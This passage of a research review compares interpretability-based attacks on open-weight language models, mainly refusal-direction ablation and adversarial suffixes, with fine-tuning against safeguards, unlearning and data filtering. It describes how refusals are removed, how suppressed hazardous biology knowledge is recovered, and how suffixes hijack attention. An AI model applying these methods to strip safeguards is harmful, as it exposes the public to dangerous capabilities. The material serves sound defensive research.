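Kuo and colleagues found refusal directions with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done, but they edited only one layer at a time. They tried strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2, where 1 removes the direction from the layer's output and 2 reverses it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this made 96 settings. They counted a request as answered if the model complied under any of them.

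By that count, ablation raised success on AdvBench from 0% to 96% against SEAM and from 4% to 62% against TAR. On BeaverTails, another public set of harmful requests, it raised success from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. Ablating the ordinary model gave 97% on AdvBench and 85% on BeaverTails, so SEAM provided hardly any protection on the first and only a little on the second.

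TAR resisted better, but it damaged the model's general ability. Before any attack, the model with TAR scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for the one with SEAM. Few developers would accept such a loss. Some of TAR's resistance may come from this damage, because a weaker model is less able to produce an answer that the judge counts as harmful.

The team also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer so that it starts out agreeing. This requires control over the text the model continues but no knowledge of its internals. Against SEAM on the 8B model, prefilling alone never raised success by more than nine points. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, it raised success on BeaverTails from 1% to 34%, compared with 16% for ablation.

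### How much depends on the search

Counting the best of 96 settings can make a weak attack look strong. If each setting had only a 1% chance of producing an answer that the judge marked as harmful, and the settings were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62\%.$$

Real settings are not independent, but the example shows why the success rate of a single setting matters. Kuo and colleagues also measured this rate, choosing settings either at random or by their success on separate validation requests. The table gives the rates in per cent.

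| Test | Safeguard | No attack | One random setting | One validated setting | Five validated settings | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 30 | 47 | 68 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 30 | 40 | 56 | 77 |

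The result for SEAM holds up under this test. A single edited model answered 84% of AdvBench requests and 58% of BeaverTails requests. It answered 8% on HarmBench, but this seems to be due to an unlucky choice of setting, since the best five settings together reached 90%. An attacker would notice the failure after a few requests and try the next setting.

The result for TAR is much weaker. On BeaverTails, the best single setting raised success from 5% to 6%, so nearly all of the increase to 26% came from trying many edits on each request. An attacker who does this gets up to 96 answers to each question and must work out which one is correct. Editing one layer at a time is also a weak form of ablation, because later layers can add the direction back. Editing every layer might work better.

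The figures for TAR are also inconsistent within the paper. The main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the table of search budgets gives 68% and 77%. According to the caption, the last column of that table repeats the search from the main results, and the paper does not explain why the figures differ. The 33% is also inconsistent with the other HarmBench figures, because five validated settings reached 56% and a subset of the settings cannot beat the full set. For the 1B Llama model with SEAM on BeaverTails, three tables give 23%, 38% and 43%. The team may have trained some of the models more than once, which might explain the discrepancies. Given these discrepancies, only the large differences in this paper deserve much weight.

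### Whether fine-tuning fails where ablation works

Even if ablation breaks a safeguard against fine-tuning, it may have no advantage over fine-tuning, which may break the safeguard too. Kuo and colleagues compared the two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using BeaverTails requests and a different judge, BeaverDam-7B, a classifier from the makers of BeaverTails. Besides TAR and SEAM, they tested two older defences, RepNoise and Vaccine, and their own defence against ablation, ART. Success rates are in per cent.

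| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Ablation | Ablation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 | 22.4 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 | 11.2 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 | 22.2 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 24.6 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 32.6 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | −11.8 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 | 4.4 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 24.0 |

Ablation beat fine-tuning by 22 points on the unprotected model. Its lead was about two points larger on the model protected with SEAM and about ten points larger on the one protected with TAR, so most of its lead on the protected models did not come from their protection.

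The comparison also handicaps fine-tuning. Each model was trained on 100 harmful examples mixed with 900 film-review sentences from SST-2. That mixture suits an attacker who has to hide harmful data from a fine-tuning service, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to dilute the data. Fine-tuning was also run only once, while ablation elsewhere in the paper gets the best of 96 settings. The choice of judge makes a large difference too, as ablation's success rate against TAR on BeaverTails was 26% in the main results and 83% here.

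In this test, SEAM did little to protect the model against fine-tuning, whose success rate fell only from 76.6% to 73.4%. Wang and colleagues had reported far better protection. When they trained Llama 2 7B on data that was one-fifth harmful, its harmfulness score rose to 76.6% without SEAM and only 9.5% with it. With purely harmful data and a high learning rate, the protected model collapsed, and its average on four ability tests fell from about 51% to under 30%.

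Several differences could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues prepared SEAM with harmful examples from BeaverTails and attacked it with others from the same collection. Kuo and colleagues prepared it with a different dataset, on a different model. SEAM may depend on the attacker's data resembling the developer's, although Wang and colleagues found that it still worked when they attacked with categories of harm it had not trained on. Kuo and colleagues may also have trained a weaker version of SEAM than the original. Either way, they did not show ablation succeeding on a model that fine-tuning could not break.

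Other work gives further reason to doubt that such models exist yet. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few training steps. They tested six of the defences on each of four models, fine-tuning every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. In all 72 of these runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start.

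On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with average harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The six defences did not include TAR or SEAM, but CTRAP, like TAR, simulates an attack during training, and SDD, like SEAM, ties harmful learning to a loss of ability.

Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Qi and others found that changing the random seed, training software, schedule or data was enough to overturn the conclusions of the original tests of TAR. Hossain and colleagues say the whole field has a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because each team chooses its own attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

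One defence in *A Few Steps Further*, VAA, held against the attack, keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr 7B at 0.069 or below in all three runs. But the defended model had already lost ability before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Nobody seems to have tried ablation on this model, which would be a better test than TAR or SEAM because long fine-tuning failed to break it.

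Ablation still has a practical advantage against these defences, because an attacker can try dozens of settings before committing to a long training run. Against SEAM, one well-chosen edit was enough on two of the three tests, and the model lost little ability, with its MMLU score falling from 63.0% to 61.5%. So far, the safeguards have given attackers another reason to try ablation first, but they have not made fine-tuning useless.

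### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues' own defense, ablation-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to attacks that ablate a refusal direction. During training, ART computes a refusal direction at each layer and finds the layer where ablation makes harmful answers most probable. It then updates the model so that the ablated version predicts harmful answers badly and the unedited version still refuses.

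According to the abstract, ART cuts the success rates of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10–20%, which is roughly its effect on models that already have TAR or SEAM. On models with no other safeguard, ART lowered the success rate of ablation further, from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B. It also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, where the original refused none.

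Used alone, ART did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time with it and 76.6% without it. ART was the only safeguard in the comparison against which fine-tuning remained more effective than ablation.

Combining ART with TAR lowered both figures, to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. An attacker chooses the method that works best, so the relevant figure is 67%. By that measure, the combination is the best protected model in the comparison, but it still answers two-thirds of the harmful requests after ablation, which takes no training. Interpretability can therefore make a developer's job harder, because protecting a model's weights requires defending against both kinds of attack, and a defence against one may not help with the other.

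ART also simulates removing only one direction from one layer, but an attacker can use the stronger methods that Young tested.

### Spreading refusal more widely

Other developers have tried to train models to refuse in a way that a single direction cannot capture. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) note that chat models usually refuse in the same few words. They suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction, so they trained models to refuse at greater length. Each new refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains why the request is unethical. The training set had 4,289 such refusals, written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary questions with answers.

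The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after ablation | Long refusals, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

Ablation also did more damage to the models with long refusals. The Llama model's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its answers became incoherent. This fits the idea that refusal had become entangled with other abilities. Ablation also reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B model but by only 13% in the one with long refusals, which fits the same idea. Similarly, Kuo and colleagues found that TAR's activations for harmful and harmless prompts stayed further apart after ablation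 than SEAM's did.

These results are impressive against the attack that Abu Shairah and colleagues used, which removes one direction. They may not hold against stronger versions, since Gemma 4 31B withstood plain ablation in Young's tests but hardly refused after ARA. Abu Shairah and colleagues focused on ablation and did not design their training to resist fine-tuning. A few thousand examples taught the models to refuse at length, and there is no obvious reason a few hundred others could not teach them to stop refusing.

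A developer can also start earlier and build safety into pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested versions of SmolLM2 1.7B that an earlier project had pretrained with different combinations of four measures:

- The project kept only text that a classifier rated as safe.
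- It rewrote unsafe text as educational or cautionary material.
- It added tags that mark harmful content.
- It added dialogues in which the model refuses.

Agnihotri and colleagues gave each version 50 harmful prompts before and after ablation. The version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused the most prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues made refusals more durable, and the version with all four measures changed least. The researchers conclude that safety training should spread its signals across many model features.

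The attack may have been too weak to support this conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. Agnihotri and colleagues say they centred the activations within each set of prompts, subtracting that set's own average, before looking for the direction along which the activations varied most. If the activations average (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, centring changes both averages to (0, 0) and removes the difference that defines the refusal direction. The method then finds a direction along which prompts of the same kind differ from one another, which may have little to do with refusal.

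The study's other results suggest the same weakness. Ablation did not reduce refusals in Qwen3, although other researchers have ablated Qwen3 models successfully. The code may differ from the description, since the attack did remove many refusals from Llama 3.3 and the ordinary SmolLM2. But the study used 50 prompts per model and an attack of uncertain strength, so it cannot show that safety pretraining withstands ablation, and it did not test fine-tuning. Pretraining on filtered data might have a more lasting effect if the model never learns the dangerous material.

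### Giving the attacker false answers

The most unusual defense assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals. *Fool's Gold*, which Mark Russinovich of Microsoft published in August 2026, trains a model to give wrong answers once someone has ablated it. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual, but after ablation it answers them fluently and gets at least one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps.

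Training simulates ablation while the model runs, and minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{ablated}}(\text{false answer}) \;-\; \log p(\text{refusal}) \;+\; 2D.$$

The first term makes the ablated model give the false answer, and the second makes the unedited model refuse. $D$ measures how far the unedited model's predictions on harmless text differ from the original model's. Further rounds of training repeat the attack, collect the model's answers, and teach it to prefer the wrong answers over those that would still have worked.

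Training can make a behaviour depend on ablation. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker phrase under simulated ablation. On new prompts, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real ablation and 99.98% after it. When he trained the model to produce the phrase in the normal way, it appeared in 78.31% of answers before ablation and 0.14% after.

He tested the full defence on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After ablation, 51–90% of their answers had a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to a GPT-4.1 judge. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in ablated models without the defence. A human expert's review of the judgements roughly halved the estimated gains, but they remained positive.

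The usual measures of attack success would miss this defence, because a classifier that checks only for compliance gives attacks on these models a success rate of almost 100%. Such a classifier also misses flawed answers from ordinary models. Without any defence, 45% of the answers from an ablated gpt-oss-20B had a fatal flaw.

An attacker can partly recover the truth by asking the same question many times and keeping the details that recur most often. In a small test with 64 answers per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 questions (8.3%) on Qwen3 14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5 27B. The defence also fails completely if a clean copy of the model is public, so it can only protect new releases.

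*Fool's Gold* tested several kinds of fine-tuning on the defended Qwen3 14B, and the results depended on what the model could learn from the training data. The one-prompt reinforcement learning method from *GRP-Obliteration* removed the refusals, but 63% of the model's answers to new questions still had fatal flaws, compared with 7–8% for the undefended model after the same attack. The method rewards compliance and detail, which the false answers also provide.

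Other training started from a defended model that Russinovich had already ablated. Before this training, 83% of the model's answers had fatal flaws. After 3,000 steps of training on correct answers to harmless laboratory questions, the share fell to 42%, but the answers had mostly become vaguer. The model stated about 16% of the critical details correctly both before and after this training, compared with 52% for the undefended model.

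Training on 100 answers that another company's ablated model gave to dangerous questions did much more, cutting the rate of fatal flaws to 30% and raising the share of correct details to 38%. An undefended model given the same training also got 38% of details correct, so the improvement came mainly from the knowledge in the new answers. Russinovich repeated the training with answers he had deliberately made false and saw no improvement.

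Fine-tuning was therefore the better attack on this model if the attacker had good data. An attacker who can get such data from another model may not need the defended model, unless the defended model is considerably more capable.

Interpretability tools did less to undo the defence. Russinovich searched for a direction that would switch off the false answers and found none that worked much better than a random one. Reading the activations was more useful. A simple classifier trained on activations from answers already labelled as flawed or sound scored a flawed answer above a sound one about 97% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But a classifier given only the text reached 93%, so most of this performance did not require access to the model's internals. Neither classifier could supply a correct detail that the model had never produced.

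## When the dangerous knowledge itself has been removed

A model may leave a dangerous question unanswered because it refuses or because it does not know the answer. The attacks described so far only target refusal. In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, ablation and fine-tuning barely changed scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, because the models already knew the answers. Some developers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself. They can use unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a body of knowledge, or keep the relevant text out of the training data.

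If a model lacks the knowledge, fine-tuning and ablation are no longer equivalent. Ablation can bring out what the weights contain but adds no facts. Even a steering vector trained on dangerous texts could store very little of them. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, about as much as 1,300 words of plain text. Fine-tuning can bring out hidden knowledge too, but it can also add missing facts if the attacker has texts that contain them.

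It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes that unlearning has failed if an attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data almost unrelated to the knowledge in question. Neither method could supply the facts, so the model must still have had them.

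### Ablation and fine-tuning on unlearned models

Łucki and colleagues attacked three protected versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. One was trained with RMU, the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge at the time, and another with NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model away from the correct answers. The third was trained only to refuse questions on these topics, using DPO, a common form of safety training. The researchers scored each model on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, taking as its answer whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability.

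The unprotected model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give 25%. RMU and NPO, which are meant to remove the knowledge, lowered the score to 29.9% and 29.5%. DPO, which only trained the model to refuse, lowered it slightly further, to 27.9%.

RMU retrains a few early layers so that text on a hazardous subject produces noise. For each token $t$ of hazardous text and each token $s$ of harmless text, it minimises

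$$\|M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\|M_\theta(s) - M_{\text{ref}}(s)\|_2^2,$$

averaged over all tokens. $M_\theta$ is the activation in the model under training and $M_{\text{ref}}$ the activation in the original. The first term pulls hazardous activations towards a fixed noise vector $\mathbf{u}$, scaled by $c$, and the second keeps harmless ones where they were.

A toy example shows how knowledge can survive this. Suppose two hazardous questions have the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the second number determines the answer. RMU pulls both towards (10, 0) but stops at (10, 1) and (10, −1). The average activation moves from (1, 0) to (10, 0), so the change is in the direction (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and later layers can again tell the questions apart. If training had moved both activations all the way to (10, 0), ablation would leave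 (0, 0) for both and recover nothing from that layer.

Łucki and colleagues did much the same on the real models. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the protected model's and removed the resulting direction. They also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, on either five hazardous examples or ten harmless ones from general biology. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in per cent.

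| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Ablation, with help from the original model | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Ablation, without the original model (better of two versions) | 54.6 | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| Deleting the weights that suppress the knowledge | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
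| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

Ablation restored everything that RMU had hidden, and fine-tuning on five examples restored nearly everything. The 2.3-point gap between them could be due to chance. NPO resisted both attacks better, and each recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples brought all three models back to full accuracy.

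The best ablation result requires the original model, which is unrealistic because an attacker who has it can use it instead of repairing the protected one. Łucki and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the protected model can produce a substitute for the original, but an attacker who has done this has already succeeded. Without the original, ablation reached 54.6% on RMU, seven points less than fine-tuning on ten harmless examples. On the other two models, ablation did better without the original. The paper also gives two figures for ablation on DPO with the original's help, 50.7% and 56.1%, so differences of a few points between these attacks mean little.

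Ablation also did more damage than fine-tuning here, the opposite of the usual pattern with refusals. Removing the directions from the NPO model lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, while fine-tuning raised it to 53.3%. In a parallel experiment on cybersecurity knowledge, ablation at every layer of the NPO model reduced its scores on both hazardous and general knowledge to about chance. Ablation at one layer avoided this damage but raised the cybersecurity score only from 32.7% to 35.0%, while fine-tuning on five examples raised it to 40.0%.

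The last row of the table covers the logit lens, an interpretability method that reads a model without editing it. It applies the model's final step to the activations at a middle layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there. On the RMU model, it found almost none of the dangerous knowledge at any layer, although the knowledge was intact. An attacker who relied on it would have missed knowledge that fine-tuning on ten harmless examples could recover.

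These experiments are two years old and used a small model. They also tested only four-option multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right letter may not be able to write a useful answer. Some of Łucki and colleagues' adversarial prompts restored most of the RMU model's accuracy but not its ability to hold a conversation. Still, few other experiments compare ablation and fine-tuning on the same unlearned models.

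### How few steps undo unlearning

A larger study suggests that the result was not limited to Zephyr or these methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model while training with each method. Adding one public model brought the total to 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two changed the model's internal numbers while it ran, and four changed the weights, by deleting some or by fine-tuning.

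To compare the methods, Che and colleagues subtract the general ability a model lost from the hazardous knowledge it lost, and divide by the most it could have lost:

$$S = \frac{(H - H') - (U - U')}{H - 0.25}.$$

Here $H$ is the original score on the biology questions in WMDP, $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and primes mark scores after unlearning. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered $H$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ only from 0.65 to 0.64, so $S$ = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered $H$ almost as far, to 0.28, but it also lowered $U$ to 0.27, so its $S$ was 0.09.

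The unlearned models resisted prompt attacks better than attacks that changed their activations or weights. The original model scored 70%, and the best version from each unlearning method scored 24–32%. The strongest prompt attack raised accuracy to 27–39%, while the strongest attack on activations or weights raised it to 57–71% for seven of the eight methods. The exception was TAR, which reached only 36%, but its models could barely write fluent text.

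Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although an appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. That step used 64 excerpts from biology papers that the makers of WMDP had classed as harmless, so it can hardly have taught the model the answers. The knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning, suppressed by a change that one step could reverse.

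The attack on activations was weaker evidence about interpretability than its name suggests, because it didn't require anyone to identify a feature or compare two sets of prompts. It added a perturbation to the activations at layer 5, found by gradient descent on 64 WMDP questions. Finding it took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, far more than fine-tuning needed. When Che and colleagues analysed which attacks worked on which models, the attacks on activations succeeded on much the same models as the prompts did, while fine-tuning on biology text had a different pattern of success from all the other attacks.

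They did not try ablation, which might have worked better against at least one unlearning method. The RMU model was the most resistant of the usable models in this study, scoring at most 57% after tampering, but Łucki and colleagues recovered all the knowledge RMU had suppressed in Zephyr by ablating one direction per layer. The two studies used different base models and different amounts of training, so the Zephyr result is a reason to test ablation on this study's models but doesn't show that it would work better on them.

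### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in place, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of 550 billion tokens and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for the others.

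The filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 hazardous papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to discard. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no drop in scores on tests unrelated to biology.

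O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in WMDP's biology questions. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on them, so a model can do well without any knowledge of biology. They therefore used a subset of 868 questions, excluding those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a 1,076-question version that gives the model the question with one answer at a time and counts the answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

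O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers themselves, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Unlike the short runs that undo unlearning, this attack tried to teach the models the hazardous knowledge directly. The filtered models still withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training.

The difference between filtered and unlearned models is even clearer under a gentler attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on Wikipedia articles, which contain little about biological threats, and did the same to models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations perpendicular to those it produced before. It performed best in Che and colleagues' comparison. The Wikipedia training quickly removed circuit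 breaking's protection but did not change the filtered models' scores. By the test that Łucki and colleagues proposed, the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the model's activations with perturbations optimised on 32 questions. They found these "surprisingly effective" on the multiple-choice version of the test, but the same kind of attack failed on the version without visible options. They suspect that the perturbation taught the model a general trick for multiple-choice questions, which would mean that it raised the score without providing usable knowledge. This fits the small capacity of a steering vector, which can encode a habit such as preferring certain kinds of answer but not the contents of thousands of papers.

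An attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without any tool that edits the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a short passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, and combining it with filtering resisted most attacks better than either defence alone. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

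O'Brien and colleagues also tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be willing to comply, so it can pick up that willingness from almost any text, while a specific scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. Filtering can therefore keep facts out of a model, but it doesn't replace training the model to refuse.

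The main result warrants caution. The team tested its own defence, and outside testers have often broken other defences that looked strong at first. The models were small and weak by current standards, had no chat training and answered only short factual questions. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, but the team could not test this.

The fine-tuning was also modest. The longest attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Experts who could write the dangerous version would be harder to find.

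### What a well-funded attacker can add

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test what an attacker with ample money and data could achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

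OpenAI began by removing the refusals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. The two steering methods in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues could not do this, although OpenAI used its own training system on a near-final version of the model and did not try ablation.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. Its scores rose substantially on several tests, most clearly on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. Even with the extra data, the fine-tuned model remained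 worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and a smaller part to greater skill in biology. If ablation works on the model, an attacker might get the larger part without fine-tuning, by using ablation to remove refusals and connecting the model to a search engine. The added skill in biology would still require training, because the model's activations contain no direction for a skill it has not learned.

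That remainder was small in the cybersecurity experiment. After the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. Without hints, it failed every attempt to break into a simulated network. The original model had never refused these tasks, so it had no hidden ability for an attacker to release. Most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which the model's earlier training was already meant to improve.

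OpenAI had also filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way, and found no clear difference in biology performance. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because the strict filter in that paper discarded everything that matched its list, while a model trained on the halved datasets can still learn a fact from the documents that remain.

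On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to what other open models already offered. That conclusion applies to the models of August 2025, and they acknowledge that the same training on a more capable model could produce a more dangerous result.

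### Which tool reaches further

Fine-tuning is more effective than interpretability-based attacks, but only slightly when unlearning has merely hidden the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found that ablation matched fine-tuning on RMU when they could compare the unlearned model with the original. Without the original, ablation did worse, and fine-tuning needed only ten harmless examples. Interpretability therefore gives an attacker here only one more method to try that takes few resources.

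Models trained on filtered data weaken the premise that fine-tuning removes safeguards with little effort. Unlike TAR and SEAM, filtering also leaves no opening for attacks that do not train the model. Ablation cannot uncover knowledge the model never learned, and a sparse autoencoder cannot find features for it.

Fine-tuning at least works better with better data. In *Fool's Gold*, for example, the defended model learned correct details when fine-tuned on another model's answers, but not when fine-tuned on harmless laboratory questions. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge therefore needs good data or a better model to copy from, and interpretability tools provide neither.

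## Attack prompts designed from a model's internals

An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot fine-tune it, so any help from interpretability would be help that fine-tuning could not provide. The attacker would study an open model, find an input that changes its activations as steering would, and send the same input to the closed model. Researchers have found such inputs for small open models, but it is much less certain whether the inputs transfer, meaning that they also work on a model they were not designed for.

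### How an adversarial suffix suppresses refusal

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. The standard way to produce one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG searches for tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with words of agreement. It needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but it doesn't use any interpretation of the model's internal computations.

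Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B in their 2024 study of refusal. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. With the instructions alone, the activations at the last token before the answer aligned strongly with the refusal direction. Random suffixes hardly changed this alignment, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions.

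The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The suffix therefore achieved part of what ablation does, using only text.

This result comes from one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim a full explanation. They also note that earlier work found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the model represents harm and refusal separately.

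*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) supports the finding about attention in a larger study. The researchers used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20–60%. When the researchers stopped the chat-template tokens just before the answer from attending to the suffix, nearly all the successful attacks failed.

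To measure how far a suffix takes over, they split the attention output $\mathbf{y}$ at the last of these tokens into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If $\mathbf{y}_s$ is the suffix's contribution, its share is

$$D = \frac{\mathbf{y}_s \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}.$$

For example, if the suffix contributes (2, 3) and the request contributes (1, 0), the output is (3, 3). The suffix's share is 15/18, or 0.83, and the request's is 3/18, or 0.17. GCG suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares.

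Ben-Tov and colleagues improved the attack by rewarding a large share during the search. The resulting suffixes worked on up to five times as many new requests to the same model, with no extra computation. This figure does not cover transfer to other models. Suppressing the effect inside the model at least halved the attack's success.

### Why other jailbreaks work

Handwritten and role-play jailbreaks may work differently from suffixes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse one particular successful jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares the model's activations on the jailbreak with those on the plain request, which the model had refused. For each SAE feature at each token, it estimates

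$$\text{effect} \approx \text{slope} \times \text{gap}.$$

The gap is how much higher the feature was on the plain request. The slope is how much the distance between the model's first-word predictions on the two prompts changes per unit increase in the feature. With a gap of 2 and a slope of −0.3, restoring the feature should shorten that distance by 0.6. LOCA makes the change estimated to shorten the distance most, then recalculates and repeats.

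On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about six changes restored the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only changes in its later layers worked reliably. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

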